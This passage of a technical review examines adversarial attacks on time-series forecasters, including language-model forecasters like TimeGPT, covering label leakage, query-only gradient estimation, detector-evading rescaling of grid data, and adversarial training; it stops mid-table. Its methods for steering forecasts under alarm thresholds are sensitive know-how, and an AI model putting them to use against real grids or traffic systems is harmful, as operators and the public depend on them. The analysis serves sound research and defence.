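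Neither attack uses the future sales or visits that the model forecasts. But Naveiro's attacker chooses all the alterations together, knowing every genuine observation up to the moment of the decision. Someone altering three weeks of sales data as it came in would have to predict the real sales for the rest of that period. The attacker also knows the company's model and how the company values each outcome, so Naveiro suggests that the attacker could be an insider.

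### When hitting the target improves the forecast

An attacker who does not know the true future may choose a target on the same side of the forecast as the truth, and the attack can then make the forecast more accurate. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand of 100 megawatts, and an attacker who wants a shortage sets a target of 80. The attack lowers the forecast to 92. If demand is 110, the squared error rises from 100 to 324. If demand is 90, it falls from 100 to 4, and the operator still has enough power. The attacked forecast is equally close to the target in both cases. The attack reduces the error whenever demand is below 96, halfway between the clean and attacked forecasts.

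The same can happen when the attacker aims for a particular decision. In Naveiro's first example, if 120 people visit the page, the company earns 114 from an advertisement that cost 100, and the attacker has corrected a forecast that was too low.

In the multivariate study by Liu and colleagues, some attacks appear to have made the forecast more accurate. On road traffic data, the clean quantile loss was 0.228. Their PGD-based attack lowered it to 0.219 when it altered one series and to 0.215 when it altered three. Altering five raised it to 0.277, and altering nine doubled it. On Wikipedia page views, an attack on three series lowered the loss of a defended model from 0.23 to 0.15, although the error bars were about ±0.1.

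These falls are surprising because the paper reports the worse result from two targets, one above the clean forecast and one below. If one attack raises a forecast and the other lowers it by the same amount, they can't both bring it closer to the truth. One possible reason is that when the method's shortcut restores most of the series, the few remaining changes may no longer move the forecast towards the intended target. The falls on the traffic data are also small enough to be chance.

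Some targets are close to the truth by design. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, test how precisely an attack can steer a forecast, using the target

$$t = y + 0.1\,|y|,$$

which raises every true value by a tenth of its size. An attacker at forecast time could not compute this target. They could use the same formula with the clean forecast in place of $y$, but the results might differ.

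The method itself does not depend on this choice. Feng and colleagues compare the forecast with the target in the usual way and also by frequency, using the Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves. A daily cycle in electricity use, for example, appears as a strong wave that repeats every 24 hours. Writing $\mathcal{F}$ for the normalised transform, they minimise

$$\alpha\Big(|\mathcal{F}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{F}(x)| + |\mathcal{F}(f(x+\delta))-\mathcal{F}(t)|\Big) + (1-\alpha)\Big(\|\delta\| + \text{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)\Big),$$

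where $\alpha$ sets the weight on frequency. The first term discourages changes that would disturb the input's natural rhythms. The second makes the forecast match the target's fast fluctuations as well as its slow trends, since forecasters tend to neglect the fast ones.

The tests covered six datasets and two forecasters, with changes of up to 0.25 on normalised data. For PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster, on electricity-transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, the new method reduced the forecast's average distance from the target from 0.358 to 0.198. PGD reduced it to 0.262, and the new method without its frequency terms reduced it to 0.210. Most of the improvement over PGD therefore came from the different optimiser.

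These distances measure how closely the attack controls the forecast, which it can do without making the forecast less accurate. On one set of hourly transformer readings, PatchTST's error against the truth was 0.336 without the attack, and the attack brought its forecasts to within 0.250 of the target on average. If the normalised readings have an average size of about 0.8, as they would under a standard normal distribution, the target is about 0.08 from the truth on average. The attacked forecasts would then be at most 0.33 from the truth on average, and probably closer, so the attack probably made them more accurate.

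Feng and colleagues also ran an untargeted version that pushes forecasts away from the true series, so it too requires knowing that series. It raised the error on the same hourly readings from 0.336 to 0.552, while PGD raised it to 0.514. It also raised the error more than PGD did on a second hourly dataset.

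## Attacks that can only query the forecaster

Most of the attacks so far use the model's gradients, which an attacker can compute only with a copy of the model, and commercial forecasters don't provide one. For example, customers of TimeGPT, a pretrained forecaster, send it a series over the internet and receive a forecast, while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

An attacker without labels or gradients can still evaluate any of the surrogate objectives, because each one depends only on forecasts and on series the attacker already has. It is harder to find out which way to alter each reading. Miermont and colleagues' attacker on mobile networks changed one reading at a time, so three queries covered every option. An attacker can't try every combination when there are 96 readings to raise or lower.

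### Measuring a gradient with queries

The attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging one reading at a time. Let $L(x)$ be the surrogate loss for input $x$, $\eta$ a small nudge, and $b_i$ a vector with a 1 at reading $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The two-sided finite difference is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+\eta b_i) - L(x-\eta b_i)}{2\eta}.$$

Suppose the one-step linear forecaster with weights of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.2 on the latest, middle and oldest readings has a clean forecast of 10, and the attacker's target is 12. Raising the latest reading by 0.01 lowers the squared distance to the target from 4 to 3.952, and lowering it by 0.01 increases the distance to 4.048. The estimated gradient for the latest reading is $-0.096/0.02 = -4.8$, which matches the true gradient. Four more queries give estimates of 2 for the middle reading and −0.8 for the oldest. The attacker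 therefore raises the latest and oldest readings and lowers the middle one to move the forecast toward the target.

Each step of this attack requires two queries for each reading in the input window, or 192 for a window of 96 readings. Chen and colleagues used the method on electricity demand forecasters in 2019. Their attacker knows the type of model, such as a recurrent network, but not its parameters, and sends queries as a customer of a forecasting service might.

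*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) describes an attack that pushes demand forecasts away from a reference, which the attacker takes from past demand or a second forecaster. At each step, the attack alters only the weather inputs with the largest gradients. This doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the attacker has to measure every gradient to find the largest. With four weather inputs at each of 72 hours, one step takes 576 queries.

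The sparse attack, which alters ten inputs per step, raised the MSE 2.4 times as much as PGD did for one type of forecaster and 3.4 times as much for another. PGD seems to have altered a single weather variable at all 72 hours, so the sparse attack's advantage may come from its wider choice of variables. The sparse attack also chooses its ten inputs again at each step, so it can alter more than ten in total.

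Chao and colleagues then fed the false forecasts into a simulation of a grid restarting after a blackout. In one part of the grid, a restart step failed because the actual load was 2,844 kilowatts, 22 more than forecast. They assume the clean forecast is accurate, so they count the whole shift caused by the attack as error.

### Recording the forecast instead of the loss

Finite differences give poor results when the surrogate label is the model's own forecast, because the gradient vanishes at the clean input. For a linear forecaster, nudging a reading up or down moves the forecast equally far, so the two losses are equal and the estimated gradient is zero. Comparing each nudged input with the clean one takes fewer queries, but every estimate comes out positive, because the loss is zero at the clean input and any nudge that moves the forecast increases it. The attacker would then raise all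 three readings by 0.1 and shift the forecast by 0.09, while the best perturbation shifts it by 0.19.

An attacker who records the forecasts themselves avoids this problem. If raising the latest reading by 0.01 raises the forecast by 0.012, the weight on that reading is 1.2. For a forecaster with 96 inputs and 48 outputs, the attacker can estimate the full 48 × 96 Jacobian with 97 queries, one for the clean forecast and one for each nudged reading. This gives roughly what a white-box attacker knows about the forecaster near that input. The attacker can then run power iteration, or compute the gradient for any target, without another query.

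These measurements are less reliable when the forecaster is a language model. LLMTime writes a series out as text and has a model such as GPT-4 continue it. The model samples its answer, so the same input can produce different forecasts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, take the median of five runs to reduce this variation. Doing the same in an attack would turn 97 queries into 485. The variation can also hide the effect of a very small nudge, while a large one may no longer reflect the slope at the clean input.

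### Nudging every reading at once

An attacker can reduce the number of queries per step by changing all the readings together in a random direction $u$ and measuring the effect on the loss. With $q$ random directions, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\eta u_j)-L(x-\eta u_j)}{2\eta}\,u_j.$$

The estimate moves towards $u_j$ if the loss rises along $u_j$, and away from it if the loss falls. Each step takes $2q$ queries, regardless of the input's size. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses this estimator on scanned documents, where measuring every pixel separately would take far too many queries.

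However, the estimate becomes less accurate as the number of inputs grows. With $q$ normally distributed directions and $d$ inputs, the alignment between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/(q+d-1)}$, where 1 is perfect. For 96 inputs, ten directions give an alignment of 0.31 and 96 directions give 0.71. Using 96 directions takes 192 queries, and nudging the readings one at a time would give an almost exact gradient for the same number. Random directions therefore suit an attacker who prefers many rough steps to a few accurate ones.

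### Directional Gradient Approximation

Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), an attack on language-model forecasters that uses only two queries. They first consider pushing the forecast away from its clean value, using two opposite random changes to estimate the gradient. They reject this objective because they think targeted attacks work better on forecasters, since a target gives the optimiser a definite direction.

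Their target $t$ is white noise, a series of independent random draws from a normal distribution. The attacker also draws a random probe $\theta$, with one small number for each past value. The two queries return the clean forecast $f(x)$ and the forecast $f(x+\theta)$. The attacker computes how much the probe changed the distance to the target,

$$D = \|f(x+\theta)-t\|_1 - \|f(x)-t\|_1,$$

and then calculates an approximate gradient and a perturbation:

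$$g_i = \frac{D}{\theta_i}, \qquad \delta_i = \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(g_i).$$

The distance $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences at each step.

$D$ is the same for all 96 readings, so the sign of $g_i$ is the sign of $D$ times the sign of $\theta_i$. The perturbation therefore has the same signs as the random probe if $D$ is positive and the opposite signs if $D$ is negative. The randomly drawn probe narrows the $2^{96}$ possible sign patterns to these two, and the queries only determine which one is used.

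For a linear forecaster, reversing all the signs reverses the shift without changing its size. DGA therefore moves such a forecast no further, on average, than random signs, which require no queries. If the forecaster gives 96 readings equal weight, a random pattern produces about 8% of the largest possible one-step shift. An attacker who tried 100 random patterns and kept the best would reach about 28%. With 97 queries, finite differences would reveal the pattern that produces the largest shift.

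Even the choice between the two patterns is unreliable, because taking signs discards the sizes of the probe's entries. If the probe changes the linear forecaster's three readings by 0.03, 0.08 and −0.05, the forecast falls by 0.014. But if the attacker changes each reading by the full 0.1 with the same signs, the forecast rises by 0.05. For a linear one-step forecaster with many similarly weighted inputs, this reversal happens in about one case in six when the probe's entries are uniformly distributed, as in the published code.

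Liu and colleagues' code estimates the gradient from one probe and two forecasts. Averaging over more probes would normally improve the estimate, but some entries in these probes are close to zero, and dividing by them produces huge values that dominate the average. Probes whose entries are each $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ would solve this problem and prevent the reversals.

The code also appears to step in the wrong direction. The attack's stated aim is to reduce the distance to the target, so it should subtract $\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(g)$ from the input, but both the code and the written formula add it. If a probe brings the forecast closer to the target, $D$ is negative and the attack applies the opposite pattern, which should move the forecast further away.

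This changes the direction in which the attack is likely to move the forecast, though it may matter little for accuracy, since the target is random and contains no information about the future. The target values centre on the data's mean. If the forecast is half a standard deviation above the mean at every step, about 69% of the target values lie below it. An attack that pulled the forecast towards the target would therefore tend to pull it towards the mean, while the published version would tend to push it further away.

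Liu and colleagues also describe the attack as making forecasts resemble a random walk, but the code uses white noise, which is a different kind of series. Each value in white noise is independent of the one before, whereas each value in a random walk is the previous one plus a random step, so the series wanders. If the steps have a standard deviation of 1, the random walk has a standard deviation of nearly 7 after 48 steps, while that of white noise remains 1.

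### Did the attack beat random noise?

Liu and colleagues compared DGA with Gaussian noise of the same size on five datasets and eight forecasters, with a budget of 2% of each dataset's mean. The results for TimeGPT varied widely:

| TimeGPT | Clean | Random noise | DGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, hourly transformer data (ETTh1) | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
| MSE, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |

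On the transformer data, DGA raised the MAE by only 3%, which gives little support to the claim in Liu and colleagues' abstract that attacks do much more damage than random noise. On exchange rates, DGA more than doubled the MSE, while noise raised it by 29%. However, a perturbation budget of 2% is large for exchange rates, which usually move by less than that in a day.

Noise did more harm than DGA in 7 of the 80 comparisons across all the forecasters and datasets. These included the MSE of Time-LLM, a forecaster built on a language model, on ETTh1, and the MSE and MAE of TimesNet, a conventional neural forecaster, on exchange rates. The comparisons are not independent, since each attack contributes both an MSE and an MAE, but DGA did more harm too often for chance to be a likely explanation.

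The linear calculation doesn't predict this advantage. If the rises in TimeGPT's exchange-rate MSE came only from the shift term, DGA moved the forecasts about twice as far as noise did. TimeGPT may respond in a strongly nonlinear way, or the forecasters may be more sensitive to DGA's kind of perturbation, which changes every reading by the full budget, while Gaussian noise changes some readings a lot and others hardly at all. A better comparison would shift every reading by the full budget in a random direction, without any queries. If that did as much damage as DGA, the two queries would have contributed nothing.

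Language-model forecasters are often sensitive even to random noise. Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise to eight series from the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting data. The noise raised the MAE of five of the six language models by between 5% and 43%, and slightly lowered that of the sixth. The MAE of two small linear models changed by at most 0.2%. However, Park and colleagues trained only the linear models on each noisy input series, which let these models average out some of the noise.

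In another test, the series were exact mathematical functions on a scale from 0 to 1. LLMTime with GPT-4 predicted the clean series almost perfectly, but noise with a standard deviation of just 0.001 sharply increased its error. Park and colleagues suggest the cause may be how language models split numbers into tokens, the pieces of text they process, since a tiny numerical change can alter a token completely.

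Adding noise can also improve forecasts. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) tested nine language models on ETTh2, another set of hourly transformer readings, and found that noise usually lowered their errors. Small amounts tended to work best. In a linear forecaster, noise that averages to zero can only raise the average squared error, so the improvement also suggests a nonlinear response. Differences in the data may explain why the two findings disagree, since noise spoils the exact pattern of a mathematical function, while real transformer readings are already noisy.

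Liu and colleagues found that DGA raised errors more for forecasters based on language models than for conventional ones. This difference may reflect general instability more than a special weakness to targeted attacks, given how the language models respond to plain noise.

### Better ways to spend queries

An attacker with a few hundred queries can do better than DGA by searching only the changes that are likely to affect the forecast. *TSFAdv* (ICML 2026) builds on Natural Evolution Strategies, a method that tries random perturbations around the current input, weights each one by the loss it produces, and averages them to get a direction. *TSFAdv* measures how sensitive forecasters are to changes in the size and timing of the waves of different frequencies that make up the input, then uses these measurements to guide the random perturbations.

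The alignment formula shows why this can save queries. Suppose the forecast depends mainly on ten frequencies. The wave at each frequency takes two numbers to describe, so the attacker searches over 20 numbers instead of 96. With ten random directions, the alignment rises from 0.31 to 0.59. If the forecast also depends heavily on other frequencies, the attacker misses part of the gradient. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already applied a simpler version of the idea to image classifiers by restricting the same search to low frequencies.

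*TSFAdv* was tested on seven forecasting architectures with a budget of 200 queries. One round of two-sided finite differences would take 192 queries for a single series of 96 readings and 1,344 for seven related series. The attack achieved a median improvement of 38.78% in dynamic time warping distance, which compares the shapes of two series after stretching or compressing them in time, and 26.47% in a measure of how much their slopes disagree.

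These percentages describe gains in attack strength, not increases in MSE or MAE. Their meaning also depends on whether the reference series is the clean forecast or the true future. Dynamic time warping (DTW) can understate some timing errors. If an attack moves a forecast peak in electricity demand from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m. without changing its height, the DTW distance may stay small, although the operator would have power ready at the wrong time.

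Other attacks don't estimate gradients at all. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes nVITA, which alters only a few values in each window. It starts with random candidates, each specifying which values to change and by how much. It then combines and mutates the candidates, and keeps those that do best. Because nVITA only compares losses, a zero gradient doesn't stop it, but it may need thousands of iterations.

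To reduce the number of queries, Xiao and colleagues train a small neural network on perturbations that nVITA has already found. The network learns which readings to alter and by how much, so it can produce new perturbations with few or no further queries. The attacker still has to run the original search, so the method is useful only for repeated attacks. Xiao and colleagues count a change in the prediction in either direction as success. In a near-linear forecaster, reversing the sign of a perturbation therefore gives one that works about equally well. A network trained on both might average them and cancel the change, even if it correctly identified the most sensitive readings.

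### Exploiting a forecaster that is nearly linear

Some forecasters are predictable enough to attack without any queries. Anand and Pappas study SpaceTime, a state-space model, which summarises the past in a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it by a linear rule with each new reading. SpaceTime adds some nonlinear steps, but they argue that it still behaves almost linearly for small changes to its input. In their main example, the model predicts 12 hours of a customer's electricity use from the previous 84 hours.

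The hidden state can amplify false readings. If its update rule multiplies a disturbance by 1.1 at every step, the disturbance is about 3.1 times as large after 12 steps. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about 28% of its original size. Anand and Pappas show that unstable update rules can make the worst-case shift grow exponentially with the length of the input window or the forecast.

Two detectors were tested as limits on the attacker. One raises an alarm when the gap between the data and the predictions exceeds 400, a threshold that causes two or three false alarms a year. The other uses a neural network to compress and reconstruct the input, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Its threshold causes four or five false alarms a month. In tests on forecasters trained to resist attacks, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of 236 under the first detector and 634 under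 the second. The same attacker can therefore make much larger perturbations when the operator chooses a different detector.

Anand and Pappas's gradient attack is a version of PGD that moves the input a fixed distance at each step and stops when the detector would raise an alarm. Its objective measures error against the true future. They write only "target" in the algorithm, but their discussion makes clear that this is the series the forecaster is meant to predict.

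Their model-free attack replaces the gradient with an assumption. If the forecaster is nearly linear, multiplying every past reading by 1.1 should multiply the forecast by about 1.1. The attacker can then choose how large to make the forecast by rescaling the history. Let $\|y\|$ be the Euclidean length of the true future, $r$ the length of the attacked forecast, and $\beta$ the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they have the same shape. The squared error is

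$$r^2 - 2\beta r\|y\| + \|y\|^2.$$

The attacker sets this equal to $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is an error just below the alarm threshold, and solves for $r$:

$$r = \beta\|y\| \pm \sqrt{\kappa^2 - (1-\beta^2)\|y\|^2}.$$

Suppose the true future has a length of 2,500, $\kappa$ is 400 and the clean forecast is perfect, so that $\beta = 1$. The attacked forecast should have a length of 2,900 or 2,100, so the attacker multiplies all 84 readings by 1.16 or 0.84. If $\beta$ is 0.99, the difference in shape accounts for much of the permitted error, and the factors are about 1.07 and 0.91. These changes are large compared with the 2% budget in the DGA tests.

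Anand and Pappas report that model-free attacks cause at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. Their results on three further datasets, with the detector based on prediction error, show a larger gap:

| MAE | Clean | PGD | Rescaled history |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

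PGD is a weak baseline here. It raised the error on US births by only 0.1%, and the forecaster's error on river flow was lower under PGD than on clean input. In the electricity test, the smallest step size was $10^{-5}$, so a thousand steps would move the input by at most 0.01 in total. Rescaling moves the input most of the way to the alarm threshold in one step. PGD with larger steps could also have approached the threshold, so the 33% figure doesn't show that gradients are of little use. In the electricity test, rescaling performed about as well as PGD with small and moderate steps.

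The rescaling attack needs no access to the model, but it uses the true future, because the formula contains $\|y\|$. At forecast time, the attacker would have to estimate this length, perhaps from the same hours on the previous day. In the example with $\beta = 1$, an attacker who expects a length of 2,500 raises the forecast to 2,900. If the true length turns out to be 2,600, the error is only 300, but if it is 2,400, the error is 500 and triggers the alarm. In this attack, knowing the true future mainly helps the attacker get as close as possible to the threshold without crossing it.

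The guarantee against detection also covers only the gap between the forecast and the true future. A detector that compares incoming readings with earlier predictions might flag a sudden 16% jump as soon as the false data arrived, before the forecaster produced its first false forecast.

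## Attacks with and without the true future, compared

The 2022 traffic study by Liu and colleagues most directly measures how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the true future. They ran nearly the same attack with and without the true future, and the difference was small.

### The traffic experiment

The target was Graph WaveNet, a graph neural network that takes an hour of traffic speeds from every road sensor, in five-minute steps, and predicts the next hour. The main dataset, PeMS-BAY, covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a second, METR-LA, covers 207 in Los Angeles.

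The attacker without labels uses the clean forecast plus noise of at most 0.05, on a scale where speeds run from 0 to 1, as the surrogate label. To choose which sensors to alter, the attacker does a trial run of PGD to get the gradient of the loss for each sensor's readings, averaged over a batch of 64 windows. The attacker then discards the negative entries, ranks the sensors by the size of what remains and keeps the top 10%, about 32 sensors in the Bay Area.

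A second run of PGD alters only those sensors, in five steps of 0.1 with a limit of 0.5, which is half the full range of speeds. If the range were 0 to 80 mph, the attacker could turn a reading of 65 into 25, so the attack is small only in the number of sensors it alters. The attacker also has to estimate the latest readings, again with the forecaster, because Liu and colleagues assume they have not arrived yet.

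| Attacker on PeMS-BAY | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model but no labels | 1.975 | 6.133 | 211% |
| Has the model and the labels | 2.029 | 6.471 | 219% |
| Has a surrogate model and no labels | 1.977 | 4.564 | 131% |

Liu and colleagues report the first two rises as 67.8% and 68.7% because they divide by the attacked error instead of the clean error. By either calculation, hiding the model from the attacker reduced the damage far more than hiding the true future did.

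Choosing the sensors carefully mattered less than expected. With randomly chosen sensors, the attack without labels still raised the MAE to 5.90. Computing the perturbation specifically for the sensors to be altered mattered more. When Liu and colleagues computed a perturbation for all the sensors and then kept only the part on the chosen ones, the MAE reached only 4.60.

### Separating the label from the other differences

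The gap between 211% and 219% could reflect more than the value of the labels. For the attack with labels, Liu and colleagues retrained the forecaster and gave the attacker the latest readings as well as the future ones. The retrained model had a slightly higher clean error and may have been more or less sensitive to perturbations. The latest readings would help any attacker, with or without labels.

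The study also lists an attack as PGD on random sensors, with an MAE of 4.99 without labels and 6.15 with them. This gap overstates the value of the labels, because an appendix lists the 6.15 under the improved method, which computes the perturbation for the chosen sensors alone. The matching result without labels is the 5.90 above. Relative to their own clean errors, these two attacks raised the MAE by 199% and 203%.

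A better test is to calculate the cross term from the study's clean RMSE, attacked RMSE and RMSE of the shift. All three come from the same model, so retraining does not distort the result.

With labels, the clean RMSE was 4.25, the shift was 10.73 and the attacked RMSE was 12.18. Using labels roughly tripled the alignment between shift and error, from a very low 0.05 to 0.17. The cross term was 15.2, which accounted for 12% of the added squared error, compared with 4% without labels. If the labelled attack had produced the same shift with no alignment, the attacked RMSE would have been 11.5 instead of 12.2.

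An attacker who knows the answer might be expected to do better than 0.17. The gradient explains why this one did not. For squared error it is

$$\nabla_\delta \|e+s\|^2 = 2J^\top(e+s),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the forecaster at the current input. At the first step $s$ is zero, and the clean error $e$ determines the direction. After a few steps $s$ is more than twice as large as $e$, and the attack mostly pushes the forecast further along the path it has already taken.

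The labelled attack also moved the forecast further, by 10.7 compared with 9.7. The retrained model, the latest readings or the first step could explain this. Five steps of 0.1 move a reading by the full 0.5 allowed only if they all go the same way. If the first goes the wrong way, the other four leave the reading only 0.3 from where it started. An attacker who starts from random noise is more likely to take a wrong first step than one who starts from the real error. If this is the cause, a few extra steps would remove most of the labelled attack's advantage.

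### Two cities with different clean errors

Knowing the true future should matter less when the attack can shift the forecast by much more than the forecaster's error on clean inputs. The two traffic datasets are a good test of this because the same attack, run without the true future, shifted the forecast a lot relative to that error in the Bay Area and only a little in Los Angeles.

| Attack without labels | Bay Area | Los Angeles |
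|---|---|---|
| Clean RMSE | 4.02 | 11.84 |
| RMSE of the shift | 9.70 | 6.68 |
| Attacked RMSE | 10.67 | 13.67 |
| Attacked RMSE if alignment were 0 | 10.50 | 13.60 |
| Attacked RMSE if alignment were 1 | 13.72 | 18.52 |

Squared error rose by 604% in the Bay Area, which is 57% of the rise that perfect alignment would have given. In Los Angeles it rose by 33%, or 23% of the possible rise. Not having the true future therefore reduced the attack's potential effect by a much larger share in Los Angeles.

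Liu and colleagues ran the attack with labels only on the Bay Area data, where labels could help the attack less. If labels had produced the same alignment of 0.17 in Los Angeles, squared error there would have risen by about 51% instead of 33%. The actual increase might be larger, since a smaller shift makes the gradient depend more on the clean error. The finding that labels hardly matter may therefore not apply to weaker attacks or less accurate forecasters.

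In Los Angeles, the attack raised the mean absolute error (MAE) by 22%, from a clean value of 6.35 to 7.72, with an average shift of only 2.65. This looks odd at first because, in the simplest one-step case, an attacker without labels cannot raise the MAE until the shift exceeds the clean error.

The averages don't show how unevenly the attack moved the forecasts. Suppose 100 forecasts each have an error of 6, and the attack moves ten of them by 26 and leaves the rest alone. The average shift is only 2.6, but the ten altered forecasts have errors of 20 or 32, depending on the direction, and the overall MAE rises from 6 to about 8. The rule applies to each forecast separately. In Los Angeles, the RMSE of the shift was 2.5 times its mean absolute value, about twice the ratio for a normal distribution, so a minority of forecasts probably moved far.

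### One false value for each reading

The 2026 study by Su and colleagues appears to contradict the traffic result. In their main comparison, an attack that used labels did several times as much damage as one that only estimated the direction of error. However, they required every attack to use one false value for each reading across all the input windows that contain it.

If $v_t$ is the reading at time $t$ and $p_t$ is the change to it, their attacker solves

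$$\max_{p_t} \sum_{i\,:\,v_t \in x_i} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p_t| \le 0.1\,|v_t|,$$

where the sum covers every window $x_i$ that includes the reading, and $\delta_i$ collects the shared changes that fall within that window. At each of ten steps, the attacker sums the gradients across these windows, adds a momentum term that carries over part of the earlier gradients, and moves each reading by up to 1% of its value.

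The other attacks in the comparison compute a separate perturbation for each window. Su and colleagues adapted them by randomly picking one of the resulting changes for each reading. The table shows the average rise in MSE for four forecasters, each with 96 inputs and 96 predictions.

| Attack | Uses true future | Transformer data (ETT) | Electricity use | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradients | Yes | 10.9% | 25.7% | 9.5% |
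| FGSM | Yes | 6.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Direction judgment | No | 0.8% | 1.1% | −0.1% |

The first two attacks both use labels, so the gap between them comes mainly from how they handle overlapping windows. The random choice distorts the gap between FGSM and direction judgment, so that gap is not an exact measure of how much an attack loses without the label.

Suppose a forecast depends on the difference between two neighbouring readings. The perturbation for one window raises the first reading and lowers the second, and the perturbation for the next window does the opposite. Either perturbation alone would change the forecast. But if an attack takes the change to the first reading from the first window and the change to the second reading from the next window, both readings rise and the difference stays the same.

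This mixing badly weakened even attacks with access to the model's gradients and the true future. One of them, PGD, made the forecaster SegRNN slightly more accurate on the traffic data. The mixing probably weakened direction judgment more than most attacks, because direction judgment reverses its whole perturbation when its prediction changes from "too high" to "too low". It also leaves some windows unchanged, so a random choice may select no perturbation.

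Su and colleagues also dropped the requirement in a test of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on the traffic data. The ranking reversed:

| Rise in TimesNet's MSE | One shared value per reading | Separate values for each window |
|---|---|---|
| Summed gradients, with labels | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| FGSM, with labels | 3.8% | 85.9% |
| Direction judgment, no labels | 1.2% | 105.3% |

Direction judgment now did more damage than FGSM, as long as its classifiers were trained only on earlier data. Most of its weakness in the main comparison therefore came from how Su and colleagues combined the windows.

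An attacker who knows the true future could always use the attack that works without it, so FGSM's lower score means that it used the true future poorly. FGSM gives most weight to the steps where the forecast is already most wrong, and increasing the error at those steps can require conflicting changes to the input. Direction judgment pushes all 96 predictions the same way. ATSG, another attack in the test, uses the true future but measures absolute error, which gives every step equal weight. It raised the MSE by 103.7%, almost the same increase as direction judgment.

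On the traffic data, the ten-step BIM has exactly the same scores as the one-step FGSM for all four forecasters. This could happen if no gradient changed sign over the ten steps. That would be surprising in nonlinear networks, so the iterative attacks may not have worked as intended.

Su and colleagues present the shared value as a way to make attacks practical, and it removes one unrealistic assumption. But their method still requires the attacker to know values recorded up to 191 steps later. The method would suit someone who alters archived data after those values are recorded, for example to sabotage an operator's comparison of forecasting models, although that person could also falsify the recorded outcomes. As an attack on live forecasts, it involves label leakage.

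### How much label leakage changes published results

Liu and colleagues explicitly rule out label leakage in their 2025 study of language-model forecasters, but many other studies use the true future to build their attacks.

In an early example, *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked three kinds of neural network that predict a household's electricity use or Google's share price one step ahead. Their formula uses the same symbol for the model's prediction and the label, but they call it the "correct label" in the text. The results support reading it as the true value, because with the model's own prediction as the label, the gradient would have been zero and neither FGSM nor BIM would have changed the input.

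With a budget of 0.2, FGSM raised the RMSE by 11% to 20% on the electricity data and by 13% to 16% on the share prices. BIM raised it by 22% to 26% on the electricity data and by 27% to 35% on the share prices. Mode and Hoque warn that such attacks on electricity forecasts could lead to a nationwide power outage, yet an attacker would need to know the coming hour's demand to reproduce them. In the tests they describe as black-box, perturbations built for one network raised the error of another. The attacker in those tests has no access to the second network but still has the true future values.

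The attacks in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) also use the true target. The forecasters take 23 values as input and predict the 24th. In forecasts of regional electricity use, FGSM raised the RMSE of a GRU, a type of recurrent network, from 0.02 to 0.28.

For one-step forecasts like these, the attacker uses the label only to decide whether to push the forecast up or down. The last column below estimates the attack's remaining effect without the label, assuming that the attack moves every forecast equally far, that the forecaster is unbiased and that the attacker guesses the direction at random. Each range spans the results for forecast errors of equal size and for normally distributed errors.

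| Forecaster and attack | Reported rise in RMSE, with labels | Estimated rise without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Galib and Bashyal: GRU, electricity, FGSM | 1,300% | about 1,200% |
| Galib and Bashyal: GRU, temperature, FGSM | 800% | about 700% |
| Galib and Bashyal: GRU, hurricane wind speed, FGSM | 105% | 45–53% |
| Mode and Hoque: CNN, share price, BIM | 35% | 6–8% |
| Mode and Hoque: CNN, household electricity, FGSM | 20% | 2–3% |

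Label leakage barely affects the first two results, because the attack moves the forecast much further than its usual error. It may account for most of the effect in the last two. The estimates for Mode and Hoque would be higher if the attack moved some forecasts much further than others, which seems likely. They report two hours in which FGSM moved the household forecast by more than 0.7 kilowatts, including one where the clean forecast was only 2.1 kilowatts. Still, a modest rise in error from an attack that used the true future is weak evidence of what an attacker could do without it.

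Other studies, such as the one by Tokgoz and colleagues, leave it unclear whether the attacker uses the true future. Researchers could remove this doubt by hiding all data after the time of the forecast, computing the perturbation, and only then using the later data to measure the error.

### Using past labels to test and train forecasters

An operator auditing how badly a forecaster could fail has good reason to use the true future. For last year's forecasts, the operator already has the inputs and the outcomes, and can use them in an attack to estimate the worst error that any perturbation within the budget could have caused, including one an attacker would have found only by luck. This involves no leakage as long as nobody presents the result as what an attacker could achieve at forecast time.

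Operators can also use these attacks in training. Anand and Pappas write the goal as

$$\min_f \max_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \|f(x_j+a_j)-y_j\|^2,$$

where $a_j$ is the change to the $j$th of $N$ past inputs, limited by what a detector would miss. They describe this as a game in which the defender commits to a forecaster and the attacker then responds. The defender trains the forecaster on clean data, computes attacks against it, and continues training on the altered inputs with the true values as targets. In their tests, this reduced the MAE under attack by up to 10%.

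Liu and colleagues report a much larger improvement in traffic forecasting. They trained Graph WaveNet on attacks built with the true speeds from the training period, on sensors chosen by their gradient-based method. They then tested it on later data, against attacks that also used the true speeds but targeted sensors chosen at random or by their position in the road network.

| Training | Clean MAE | MAE under attack |
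|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.03 | 6.15–6.17 |
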